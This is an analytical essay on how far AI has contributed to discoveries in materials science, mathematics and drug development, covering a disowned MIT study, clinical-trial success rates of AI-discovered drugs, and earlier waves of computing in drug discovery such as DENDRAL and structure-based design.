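In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 predicted compounds from three databases other than GNoME. Only three formed an ordered structure that was predicted to be stable and was missing from the earlier literature. Success depended heavily on the choice of target. Eleven of the 34 had a low predicted chance of disorder, were stable according to one of the databases, and had atoms that would return to their places after a small nudge. Eight of those eleven formed an ordered compound, though three of the eight were already known, and none of the other 23 did. The team found this pattern after the experiments, so it needs testing on new targets. If it holds, filtering targets this way would raise the predictive validity of the calculations, which in Scannell and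 Bosley's model usually helps more than adding candidates.

### A study that MIT disowned

In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, posted a paper about a company that had supposedly given an AI tool to more than 1,000 materials scientists in waves. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more patents and created 17 percent more products. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited it, as Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records. Even Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add little to growth over the next decade, called the paper "fantastic", according to Futurism.

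In May 2025, MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) stated that the university had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor had taken concerns about the paper to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. MIT told the author to request the paper's withdrawal, but he had not done so by the time of the statement. MIT did not publish its findings, citing student privacy laws, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong.

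Several conclusions had rested on this paper. The most important was that AI speeds up discovery in a working laboratory and that the gain carries through to finished products. If true, this would have been strong evidence against the view that testing absorbs most of what AI adds. Another was that the best scientists gain most from AI. The top tenth supposedly raised their output by 81 percent because they could tell which of its suggestions to ignore. This supported the idea that human judgment becomes more valuable as AI produces more ideas. The paper also reported that over 80 percent of the scientists who used the tool became less satisfied with their work, apparently because the AI had taken over the creative part.

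All of this could still be true, but it needs other evidence. Quanta Magazine had used the study to discuss how scientists feel about working with AI, and its editors have since marked every passage that mentions the study with an asterisk. Acemoglu and Autor said they made their doubts public because they worried the paper was influencing projections of AI's effect on science. A forecaster who took the 44 percent figure from a secondary source may still be using it.

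### Why credit tends to run high

AI companies gain customers, investors and recruits when people believe their models make discoveries, and a correction usually does them little harm. Exaggeration can also enter later, when someone repeats a claim. Sellke's post accurately said "listed as open", but a more senior colleague dropped that qualification when repeating the news. The word "discovered" is also ambiguous in medicine, where people disagree about which drugs to call "AI-discovered".

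Failures are also less visible than successes. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind was unusually open about its failures, reporting that it had run its Gemini model on 700 conjectures from Bloom's site, solving four and finding forgotten solutions to nine more. *From Solvers to Research* warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, since most of the 13 were retrieved answers and some of the 700 may never have been open. Another DeepMind team later reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 problems, or 2.5 percent, for a few hundred dollars each. If it had announced only the nine, readers could not have known whether the success rate was 2.5 percent or 90 percent. Anyone predicting how the agent will do on the next problem needs to know about the failures, though they don't make the nine proofs less valuable.

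Accounts of AI discoveries also tend to leave out human work. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it a problem was unsolved, so they learned to prompt it as if the problem were easier. Price then gave each proof to a fresh copy of the chatbot to check, and repeated this until he had a plausible proof. Price says he does not know enough mathematics to verify the results, so he and Barreto found mathematicians who could.

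The declaration of AI use in *On Erdős Problem 767* (2026) is more detailed than most. At first, GPT-5.5 Pro was no help. One author proved several small cases and the other proved a related theorem. They gave both manuscripts to the model and asked for a general conjecture. Its first suggestion was wrong, but its second became the paper's main theorem. Both "AI conjectures new theorem" and "mathematicians extend their own results" would be accurate headlines. Few papers give enough detail to choose between such descriptions, which is one reason to be careful with totals of AI discoveries. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey, tabulates 50 open-problem results involving AI but treats them as claims, not as a definitive count of solved problems.

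### Where the critics' view falls short

Some of the corrected claims came true soon afterwards. Less than three months after Weil deleted his post, Barreto and Price used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728. A forum member with a record of finding earlier solutions to such problems searched for one and found none, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026). In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians had believed it. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's top journals "without any hesitation". Much larger results followed in autumn 2026.

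The critics of October 2025 were right about the ten problems, but some drew a further conclusion. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check* that OpenAI's path to superintelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". A false announcement is good evidence that a company checks its claims poorly, but much weaker evidence about what its next model will be able to do.

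The materials claims have been borne out less, and errors in them took longer to correct. A reader corrected Barreto within hours, but the critique of the A-Lab took about three months to appear in print, and the formal correction took more than two years. When testing is slow, an inflated claim has more time to reach policymakers and forecasts before anyone can show that it is wrong.

Although a count based on company announcements will credit AI with too much, a count based on what researchers disclose will miss some of its contribution. Wouter van Doorn, a prolific contributor to Bloom's site, told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI", because the ideas were not his. Few researchers are so frank, and they have reason not to be, because their reputations depend on their own ideas. The estimates that Caparelli Piochi cites imply that at least two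 thirds of the papers that involve AI don't disclose it. Much of that undisclosed use may be no more than polishing prose, and nobody knows how much of it supplied an important idea.

Hindsight can further lower the credit given to AI. In 2014, Mario Krenn and his fellow doctoral students in Vienna spent months failing to design an experiment that would produce a particular quantum state. Krenn then wrote a program called Melvin, which found a design overnight, and four years later the experiment worked. His colleague Robert Fickler told Quanta Magazine he had felt the group "could have come up with it as well", then added, "But we didn't." The group might eventually have found a design without Melvin, so Melvin's contribution depends on how much longer that would have taken. Fickler's feeling is poor evidence of this because he had already seen the answer.

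## Do AI-discovered drugs fail less often in trials?

AI-discovered drugs seem to pass Phase I somewhat more often than other drugs. There is no good evidence yet that they do better in Phase II, which looks for signs that a drug works. The FDA has not approved any of them. These conclusions rest on a few dozen drugs, and people disagree about which of those drugs AI discovered.

### What counts as AI-discovered

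AI can find a drug's *target*, the molecule in the body that the drug acts on. It can also design the drug or match an existing drug to a new disease (repurposing). A drug counts as AI-discovered if AI did a substantial part of at least one of these tasks, though companies and analysts set different thresholds. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) points out that FDA approval records don't show whether AI helped to discover a drug.

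If AI designs a molecule for a well-known target, a successful trial mostly reflects good chemistry. If AI also found the target, success suggests AI helped work out what drives the disease. A repurposed drug has usually passed safety tests already, so passing them again reveals little about AI.

Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which blocks a protein called TYK2, may soon become the first approved drug widely described as AI-discovered. In two Phase III trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11 to 13 percent on placebo, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The FDA should decide on the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

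Nimbus discovered zasocitinib by combining physics-based simulation with machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry* calls the design "AI-driven". But in an interview with PharmaVoice, Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, rejected the label "first AI-approved drug" for a molecule that dates from 2020.

The target was not new either. Bristol Myers Squibb has sold another TYK2 drug, Sotyktu, since 2022. In a head-to-head trial, zasocitinib cleared the skin completely in 35 percent of patients and Sotyktu in 14 percent. That gap is a rough upper limit on how much AI improved this treatment, because the simulations and Nimbus's chemists also contributed, and someone might have improved on Sotyktu without AI.

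AI had a larger role in rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. The drug's Phase II trial randomly assigned 71 patients to 12 weeks of placebo or one of three dosing schedules. On average, lung capacity, measured by how much air a patient can forcibly breathe out, rose 98.4 mL on the highest dose and fell 20.3 mL on placebo.

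This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval for the rise on the highest dose runs from 10.9 to 185.9 mL, so the true improvement could be slight. The trial's main purpose was to test safety, and the safety results were mixed. Seven patients stopped taking rentosertib because of liver problems, though four of them were also taking nintedanib, an approved drug for the disease. Only 67 percent of the highest-dose group completed treatment, compared with 88 percent of the placebo group.

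Phase III dosing began in September 2026. The trial will treat about 320 patients in China for a year, and its main results should arrive around October 2029. According to one of the trial's lead investigators, nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis, so success would be much better evidence for AI than an approval of zasocitinib.

As of November 18, 2026, AIAIAI.FYI listed no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval. Khairil, Koay and colleagues (2026) write in *AI in Drug Discovery* that a limited number of "AI-assisted" drugs have reached the market. Both statements can be true, because a drug can be AI-assisted without being AI-discovered.

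### The first count

Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) made the first systematic count in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* They searched the pipelines of more than 100 "AI-native" biotech companies (those built around AI) and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Twenty-one of the 24 compounds with Phase I results had succeeded in that phase, and four of the ten with Phase II results had succeeded in Phase II.

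The count covered AI-designed molecules and vaccines, drugs aimed at AI-discovered targets, and repurposed drugs, according to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. So even the first figures combined drugs that test quite different AI abilities. Many of the outcomes came from the companies' own announcements, as *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes, and companies have little reason to announce failures quickly.

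Both samples are small, but the Phase I result is more informative. In Phase I, 21 of 24 drugs succeeded (88 percent), with an exact 95 percent interval of 68 to 97 percent. In Phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded, with an interval of about 12 to 74 percent. AI-discovered drugs could therefore succeed in Phase II much less often than ordinary drugs, or more than twice as often.

Either figure is an improvement only if it beats the success rate of ordinary drugs, and estimates of that rate differ widely. The investment research firm PitchBook puts the industry average at 40 to 65 percent in Phase I and 29 percent in Phase II, according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. The FDA's round figures are 70 and 33 percent. Santoro (2026), writing in ProMarket, puts them at about 50 and 40 percent. PitchBook can therefore present four successes in ten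 in Phase II as better than average, while Santoro presents the same result as ordinary.

If the true Phase I success rate for ordinary drugs is 65 percent, a group of 24 would have at least 21 successes only about 1.3 percent of the time. At the FDA's figure of 70 percent, this would happen about 4 percent of the time. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Phase I result, but the drugs may have been easier ones to begin with.

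The same calculation for Phase II provides almost no evidence either way. Ten ordinary drugs with a 29 percent success rate would produce four or more successes about a third of the time. The observed result is only 1.3 times as likely with a true success rate of 40 percent as with one of 29 percent.

### A comparison with similar companies

A better comparison would use ordinary drugs from similar companies over the same years. In 2026, the data company IQVIA made such a comparison between AI-enabled programmes at small biotech companies and other programmes at companies of the same type and size. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that the AI-enabled programmes had a 75 percent success rate in Phase I over the latest three years. He calls this a substantial advantage over the comparison group, but gives no figure for that group.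 The two groups did about equally well in Phase II, and too few programmes had completed Phase III to compare.

This is the best evidence so far, because IQVIA checked that each programme really involved AI and chose a sensible comparison group. The result is less dramatic than the first count. The 75 percent is consistent with Jayatunga and colleagues' data, but only slightly above the FDA's figure for all drugs. If small biotech companies usually do worse than the FDA's figure, as Roland's description implies, the advantage could still be large.

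IQVIA's sample was also small, and in most of the programmes AI had designed a molecule for a known target. Known targets tend to be safer, because earlier drugs have often shown what blocking them does. If the comparison group's drugs had riskier targets, some of the Phase I advantage came from the choice of safer targets rather than from AI.

The Phase II results would then be disappointing. Shaywitz cites evidence that drugs succeed substantially more often when researchers have strong reasons to think the target drives the disease. If AI companies chose better-understood targets than their peers, they should have done better in Phase II even without AI. Matching programmes by target as well as by company would help separate the effect of AI from the effect of target choice.

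Phase II evidence is arriving slowly. Another 2026 analysis, presented at the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), found 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials by December 2025, according to IntuitionLabs. Of these, 60 had completed Phase I and only eight had completed Phase II. That is fewer than the ten Phase II results in the 2024 count, presumably because the two analyses used different definitions. The eight drugs are about 7 percent of the total, but this isn't a success rate, since most of the others had not yet had the chance to finish Phase II.

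### When a company decides to continue

A drug usually counts as a Phase I success if it moves on to Phase II, and that is partly a business decision. Exscientia designed DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder that entered human trials in January 2020 and that many regard as the first AI-designed drug to do so. Exscientia's partner Sumitomo dropped it after Phase I. The drug had a favourable safety profile, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, but Sumitomo reportedly found that it didn't meet the study's criteria. Exscientia's chief executive later said his company had only designed the molecule, while Sumitomo made the clinical decisions.

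Absci's AI-designed antibody for inflammatory bowel disease lasted longer in the body than earlier rivals, but in 2025 the company decided to look for a partner rather than pay for further development itself. Whether that counts as a failure depends on how failure is defined. In a sample of ten drugs, reclassifying one changes the success rate by ten percentage points, almost the difference between 29 and 40 percent.

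A small company whose investors are waiting for proof that its AI works may also push a mediocre drug into Phase II. But Roland argues that if AI programmes were getting through Phase I only to fail later, their Phase II success rate would have dropped below that of their peers, and it hasn't.

That is a good test in principle, but it needs far more data. Suppose 50 percent of ordinary drugs pass Phase I and 29 percent of those succeed in Phase II. Now suppose AI companies have equally good drugs but also advance enough ineffective ones to raise their Phase I rate to 75 percent. Their Phase II rate would fall to about 19 percent. Reliably telling 19 percent from 29 percent takes about 160 completed Phase II trials, so similar Phase II rates in a small sample can't rule out this possibility.

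### How many trials would be enough?

Suppose AI-discovered drugs really do succeed in Phase II 40 percent of the time, and ordinary drugs 29 percent. Researchers would need about 140 completed trials to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. The formula is

*n* = [1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *p*₀ is the baseline rate and *p*₁ is the rate for AI-discovered drugs. The number 1.96 sets the significance level and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference.

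This assumes the 29 percent baseline is known exactly, which it isn't. If researchers have to estimate it from a comparison group, they need about 290 trials in each group. The ASCO analysis found only 117 AI-enabled drugs in trials. If three quarters of them get through Phase I, they will eventually yield about 88 Phase II results, which is too few for this comparison.

If AI doubled the Phase II success rate to 58 percent, 20 to 25 trials would probably be enough to detect the change. People should therefore be able to tell within a few years whether AI has produced an improvement that large, but detecting a moderate improvement will take much longer.

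### What a gain in Phase I is worth

A drug has to pass every stage, so the overall success rate is the product of the rates at each stage. The table starts from a 50 percent chance of passing Phase I, a 29 percent chance of passing Phase II, and a 55 percent chance that a drug entering Phase III wins approval. I chose the 55 percent figure so that the overall rate for ordinary drugs matches PitchBook's estimate of about 8 percent.

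| Scenario | Phase I | Phase II | Phase III and approval | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drugs | 50% | 29% | 55% | 8.0% |
| Phase I rate from IQVIA | 75% | 29% | 55% | 12.0% |
| Phase I rate from the 2024 count | 87.5% | 29% | 55% | 14.0% |
| Phase II rate from the 2024 count | 50% | 40% | 55% | 11.0% |
| Both rates from the 2024 count | 87.5% | 40% | 55% | 19.3% |

The last row is close to the optimists' forecasts. BioSpace quotes PitchBook's prediction that overall success could rise from about 8 to 18 percent if the early results persist. Santoro reports a similar projection by Boston Consulting Group, from 5–10 percent to 9–18 percent. Both forecasts assume that the Phase I advantage is real and that AI-discovered drugs do as well as others in Phase III. PitchBook's also treats a 40 percent success rate in Phase II as an improvement.

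Khairil and colleagues estimate instead that AI-discovered drugs still have the usual 8 to 12 percent chance of approval. None has been approved yet and very few have completed Phase III, so nobody has measured an overall success rate. This estimate, like the optimistic ones, depends on assumptions about later stages.

The Phase I gain alone would be worth having. In the table, using the Phase I success rate from the 2024 count raises the number of approved drugs per hundred candidates from 8 to 14. But a company that starts with 100 candidates would also have to run about 88 Phase II trials instead of 50. If it can't afford them all, it will delay or drop some of the drugs.

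For a company with a fixed budget, the gain is smaller. An ordinary approved drug in this example requires about 12.5 Phase I trials, 6.3 Phase II trials and 1.8 Phase III trials, counting the failures. Raising Phase I success to 87.5 percent cuts the Phase I trials to 7.2 but leaves the other numbers unchanged. Santoro gives average costs of $4 million, $13 million and $20 million per trial for the three phases, so spending on trials falls from about $168 million to $147 million per approved drug, or 13 percent. Raising only the Phase II rate to 40 percent saves 22 percent, even though it produces fewer drugs per candidate than the Phase I improvement does.

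These averages leave out most of the full cost of bringing a drug to market, which Santoro and others put at roughly $2.6 billion. Santoro also notes that Phase III often costs far more than $20 million, in which case a higher Phase I success rate would save an even smaller share of trial spending. His conclusion that AI has mainly improved the cheap stage seems right for companies short of money for trials. It is less convincing for a company with money but few good candidates, because that company would get 75 percent more drugs.

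### Why AI might help more in Phase I

Jayatunga and colleagues interpret the Phase I result as a sign that AI is good at designing or finding molecules with "drug-like properties". *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why this ability might not carry over to Phase II. Phase I mostly tests the molecule, including whether it is safe and how it moves through the body. Phase II also tests whether acting on the drug's target helps patients. AI may be better at predicting how a molecule will behave in the body than whether acting on its target will help.

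The division is only approximate, though. As Shaywitz notes, a drug can fail to help patients because too little of it reaches the right tissue, or because the company designed the trial badly. Better molecules could therefore raise Phase II success rates somewhat, even if AI never chose a better target.

Individual failures illustrate both kinds of problem. Verge Genomics used AI to identify its drug candidate for ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. In an early trial, the drug missed its main efficacy goal. Verge had expected levels of a blood protein it was using as a sign of efficacy to fall, but they rose. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) counts this among the field's high-profile setbacks. BenevolentAI used its software to identify the target for an eczema cream, which was safe in a trial of 91 adults but missed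 its goals for reducing itch and inflammation.

Whether a drug counts as a success can depend on when you count. Recursion's REC-994, a drug for malformed blood vessels in the brain, might have counted as a success after its first Phase II results, in which lesions shrank in 50 percent of patients on the high dose and 28 percent on placebo. The benefit didn't last, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025 along with two others in clinical trials.

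Schrödinger stopped developing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025, after two patients in a Phase I trial died from causes related to the treatment. The company, whose methods rely heavily on physics-based simulation, also worked with Nimbus on zasocitinib. Anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should therefore count SGR-2921 as a failure, because a definition of "AI-discovered" that includes only the successful drug would make the success rate meaningless.

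A list of failures can't show that AI-discovered drugs do badly. Even if AI raised the overall success rate from 8 to 16 percent, 84 of every 100 drugs would still fail. With more than 100 drugs in trials, the list of failures will grow long whether or not AI helps.

### The case for speed and cost

Optimists reply that AI can be valuable even if each drug is no more likely to work, because companies can find candidates faster and more cheaply. Insilico's figures are the most widely quoted. Its 22 candidates each took 12 to 18 months from project start to selection for preclinical development, compared with 2.5 to 4 years normally, according to an industry survey that BioSpace cites. Santoro reports that Insilico went from choosing a target to a finished candidate in about 18 months for $2.6 million, and puts the traditional time at four to six years.

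A candidate that took 18 months saved between one and four and a half years, depending on which traditional figure is right. These are mostly companies' own claims, and IntuitionLabs found no independent study across companies that confirmed a particular saving. But critics accept that AI saves some time. Rachel DeVay Jacobson of Powerhouse Biology, quoted in Scientific Computing World, argues that AI has failed to deliver on several promises in drug design but grants that it has substantially accelerated some preclinical work.

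Making candidates cheaper to find could save more money than the higher Phase I success rate. In the example above, each approved drug requires about 12.5 candidates. If AI cut the cost of finding each one by $5 million, a company would save about $63 million per approved drug, roughly three times what the higher Phase I rate saves on trials. Santoro argues that designing the molecule was never the expensive part. He is probably right about a single molecule, but a company also has to pay for all the molecules that fail.

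The saving in time is harder to find in industry-wide figures. Roland reports that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, partly because trials took longer to enrol patients. The average gap between trials also grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). For the 63 companies in the ASCO group, the median time from founding to a first Phase I trial was 6.5 years. That includes time spent building their AI systems, so later drugs could come faster.

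Drug candidates found sooner still have to wait for trials. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares Phase II to a toll booth with a single slow lane. In *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026), biotech investor Bijan Salehizadeh says he fears AI will help mostly with statistics and paperwork, not with enrolling patients at hundreds of sites. Another investor, Robert Nelsen, still expects AI to disrupt the industry fundamentally, but only after researchers gather more data on cells and populations and regulators allow faster trials.

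I find the optimists more persuasive when they point out that the evidence is old. DSP-1181 entered trials in 2020, and Nimbus identified zasocitinib the same year. Isomorphic Labs, which Alphabet set up to build on AlphaFold, had not disclosed a drug candidate by July 2026, despite raising $2.1 billion that May. So the trial record leaves out the drugs that optimists have the most reason to expect to do better. That makes the record a weaker guide to those drugs, but it isn't evidence that they will succeed.

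### What data would settle it

The most useful change would be for companies to publicly record AI's role in each drug before it enters Phase I. They would state whether AI found the target, designed the molecule or suggested a new use, and how well people already understood the target. Nobody could then wait until a drug succeeded to call it AI-discovered, or quietly remove the label after it failed.

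Researchers could match each AI-discovered drug with a conventionally discovered one that treats the same disease, comes from a similar company, entered trials in the same year and acts on an equally well-understood target. They should record whether each trial met its main efficacy goal separately from whether the company continued developing the drug. Then a company's decision to drop a working drug to save money, or to continue with a failing one, would not distort the comparison.

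The next two Phase III results will show whether those drugs work, but two results are too few to establish a success rate. Results for Generate Biomedicines' asthma antibody, which the company says it optimised with AI, should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029, and those for rentosertib later in 2029.

A quicker test would use drugs that AI had no part in discovering. Before each Phase II trial reports, an AI system and a panel of experts could separately record an estimate of its chance of success. Many more trials would qualify, so researchers could collect hundreds of results without waiting for more AI-discovered drugs. If the AI consistently predicted better than the experts, companies could use it to choose which drugs to test, which should raise Phase II success rates. To measure how much, a company could use the AI's forecasts to choose which drugs advance in a random half of its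 programmes, then compare the results with those from the other half.

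## Do earlier waves of computing in research predict this one?

Trials of AI-discovered drugs will take years to show how much AI has improved drug research, so sceptics also point to history. In a 2021 talk titled *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, Bender described today's AI as the third wave of computers in drug discovery, after those of the 1980s and around 2000. Companies and journalists had high hopes for both earlier waves. The tools proved useful, but the industry did not get more drugs for its money.

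### DENDRAL

AI researchers had tried to automate part of chemistry even earlier. In 1965, a group at Stanford began building DENDRAL, a program for working out the structure of molecules. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules into charged fragments and sorts them by mass, and a chemist then has to infer the original structure from the fragments. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested the problem. He was involved in NASA's search for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds there that no library on Earth contained.

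DENDRAL first used the measurements, along with rules from expert chemists, to determine which groups of atoms the molecule must or must not contain. It then listed every arrangement of the atoms that met these conditions, without repeating any. Finally, it predicted how each candidate would break up and compared the predictions with the measurements.

In *DENDRAL* (1993), Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues report that the DENDRAL program they created did about as well as non-expert chemists on the families of compounds for which it had enough rules. Stanford licensed the program to a software company after more than 15 years of academic work, but Lindsay and colleagues judged its impact on organic chemistry "quite limited" and thought few chemists had even heard of it.

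The main reason seems to be that DENDRAL rarely changed the result. It made an important contribution only when it produced roughly a dozen to a hundred candidate structures. With only a few, the chemist could probably have solved the problem without it, and with a thousand or more, the problem was still unsolved. It also couldn't handle the large molecules for which experts most wanted help. In an informal test on about a dozen published papers, DENDRAL often found other structures that fitted the published data, but further experiments supported the chemist's original answer in every case except one.

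Parts of DENDRAL outlasted the program itself. Drug companies used its method of matching pieces of molecules to search their compound collections. DENDRAL also had a large influence on AI as a model for later *expert systems*, programs built from specialists' rules.

### Designing drugs by computer

In August 1981, Discover magazine told readers that computers would spare chemists the weeks or months they spent making drugs with little chance of working. A few months later, Fortune ran a cover story on Merck's use of computers and called it the "next industrial revolution". LifeSciVC's *Four Decades Of Hacking Biotech And Yet Biology Still Consumes Everything* (2017) cites both articles and points out that they closely resemble more recent claims about AI.

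Chemists used computers in two main ways. If they knew the shape of the target protein, they could model how a molecule would fit into it and calculate which changes would improve the fit. If they didn't know the shape, they could compare effective and ineffective molecules and look for a pattern.

Clark (2006), in *What has computer-aided molecular design ever done for drug discovery?*, describes six marketed drugs that these methods helped discover. One is norfloxacin, an antibiotic launched in 1984. Chemists at the Japanese company Kyorin used an equation relating a compound's antibacterial activity to the size and shape of the groups attached to it. The equation predicted that adding a fluorine atom to one compound would make it ten times as potent. When they made the new compound, it was 16 times as potent.

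The best-known successes are the HIV protease inhibitors. HIV needs an enzyme called protease to produce infectious particles. Researchers published the enzyme's structure in 1989, and the FDA approved the first drug that blocks it, saquinavir, in 1995 and five more by 2001. *Rational Approach to AIDS Drug Design Through Structural Biology* (Wlodawer, 2002) reports that these drugs drastically reduced deaths from AIDS.

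Structures contributed more to some of these drugs than to others. Saquinavir's designers started from the biochemical fact that HIV protease cuts proteins just before the amino acid proline, which human proteases don't do. A molecule that imitated this site should therefore block the virus's enzyme and leave human ones alone. The designers then used a crystal structure to identify improvements. Merck's indinavir began with a concept from earlier work on renin, a related human enzyme, before modelling and crystal structures guided the design. Agouron, a company founded to design drugs from structures, relied on them most heavily. Its chemists determined the structure of a molecule bound to the enzyme, changed the molecule and repeated the process until they arrived at nelfinavir.

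Even without crystal structures, some protease inhibitor would probably have reached patients in the 1990s, but it might have been a poor one. *Current and Novel Inhibitors of HIV Protease* notes that the body absorbed less than 4 percent of a dose of saquinavir in its original form.

Other projects produced molecules that bound well but failed as medicines. Before nelfinavir, Agouron had announced a cancer compound called AG-331, which one of its chemists said the company had built "atom by atom" (Abate, in *Computer-Conceived Chemical Compounds Make A Debut*), but it never reached the market. Predix Pharmaceuticals used a computer to screen 40,000 compounds against a model of a brain receptor and picked 78 to test in the laboratory. Sixteen bound to the receptor, an excellent rate. The resulting anxiety drug was in Phase III by 2005, but it missed the trial's main goal the following year.

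### How much credit for dorzolamide?

Merck's eye drop dorzolamide, which the FDA approved in 1994, treats the high eye pressure that can cause glaucoma. *The evolving role of structural biology in pharma* (Chrencik, Su and colleagues, 2026), written by Merck scientists, presents the drug as an example of how the company pioneered structure-based drug design. The records of the drug's discovery are good enough to estimate what structure-based design added.

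The idea behind dorzolamide was old. The drug blocks carbonic anhydrase, an enzyme that helps produce the fluid inside the eye. Doctors had reported by 1954 that acetazolamide, which blocks the same enzyme, reduces eye pressure (*Glaucoma*). But because acetazolamide acts on the whole body, it can cause fatigue, nausea and kidney stones. An eye drop would avoid much of this.

Merck also had a prototype before the structural work that Clark describes. The compound, MK-927, dissolved in water and lowered eye pressure in animals. It came in two mirror-image forms, one of which bound to the enzyme about 100 times as tightly as the other. Crystal structures of both forms showed why, and also showed that the better form had to hold its side chain in an awkward position when it bound. Calculations suggested that this position required about 1 kilocalorie per mole of extra energy and that adding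 a methyl group would remove the need for it. The chemists added one and shortened the side chain to keep the molecule from becoming too greasy. The best of the resulting compounds was dorzolamide.

Chemists measure binding by the inhibition constant, and a lower constant means tighter binding. It was 0.61 nanomolar for the better form of MK-927 and 0.37 for dorzolamide, so dorzolamide bound about 1.6 times as tightly. Removing an energy penalty of 1 kilocalorie per mole should by itself improve binding about fivefold. Perhaps the shorter side chain offset some of the gain, or the calculation overestimated it.

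Structure-based design somewhat improved a prototype that already worked. Without it, Merck might well have developed the better form of MK-927 instead. The FDA also approved a rival eye drop of the same kind, brinzolamide, in 1998. If brinzolamide would have arrived then anyway, the whole dorzolamide project made this type of eye drop available at most four years sooner, and structure-based design accounts for only part of that gain. Its share can't be calculated exactly, because tighter binding is a crude measure of a better medicine, but it is probably well under half.

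Clark argues only that modelling can contribute significantly, and sometimes decisively, but often fails to do so. Such a contribution is quite different from designing a drug by computer, although a headline writer could describe dorzolamide either way.

### Combinatorial chemistry and mass screening

In the 1990s, companies tried to make and test far more molecules. *Combinatorial chemistry* joins chemical building blocks in every possible combination. With three positions and 100 choices for each, 300 building blocks yield a million compounds. In *high-throughput screening*, robots test huge numbers of compounds, often against a purified protein.

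The Perspectives on Pharma blog post *Another CombinA(I)torial bubble in pharma?* says that companies spent many billions on combinatorial chemistry, but very few marketed drugs came directly from it. This fits the findings of David Newman and Gordon Cragg, who catalogued the origins of new drugs approved from 1981 to 2010 and could identify only one, the cancer drug sorafenib, that began in a combinatorial library.

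One problem was that the molecules in a library tended to resemble each other. The simple version of Scannell and Bosley's model assumes that each candidate is an independent draw. Under that assumption, testing a thousand times as many candidates gives a useful gain even with a mediocre test. A million variations on a few structures amount to far fewer than a million independent draws, so the gain from testing them is smaller.

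Screening did better, particularly when combined with other methods. Researchers at Pharmacia found a starting point for an HIV protease inhibitor by screening a broad range of compounds, then improved it using crystal structures. The FDA approved the resulting drug, tipranavir, in 2005. Companies still use robots to screen compounds and combinatorial methods to build their collections, though few now expect either to transform the industry.

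### Genomics and the flood of targets

Companies may have had enough molecules but too few targets. Drews (1996), in *Genomic sciences and the medicine of tomorrow*, predicted that the Human Genome Project might reveal 3,000 to 10,000 interesting new drug targets within six years, about ten times as many as existing drugs acted on. He thought companies that kept screening compounds without knowing their targets were almost certainly doomed. Reiss (2001), in *Drug discovery of the future*, also expected at least a tenfold increase in targets, and predicted that target validation (establishing that acting on a target will help against the disease) would become a high-throughput process.

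Bender compares these forecasts with the actual numbers. Drugs acted on 483 targets at the time of the forecasts and on about 667 human proteins in 2017. Including targets in bacteria, viruses and other pathogens brings the 2017 figure to 893, which is still less than a third of the low end of the forecast.

The comparison is a little unfair to Drews. He was forecasting potential drug targets, while the 2017 count includes only targets of approved drugs, which take more than a decade to develop. Genomics did give researchers thousands of candidate targets. Reiss's failed forecast about validation matters more, because without fast validation most of those targets remain guesses.

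To find antibiotics, GlaxoSmithKline used bacterial genomes to identify genes that bacteria need to survive, and ran 70 high-throughput screens from 1995 to 2001. The screens produced only five leads, meaning compounds promising enough to develop further. Many compounds could block a purified bacterial protein but could not get into a living bacterium or stay inside.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology fits this list poorly because it advised on treatment and was never meant to discover anything, but sceptics often cite it. After Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM worked with Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, on a version that would recommend treatments using patients' records and the medical literature. Doctors at the centre trained it, partly on hypothetical patients.

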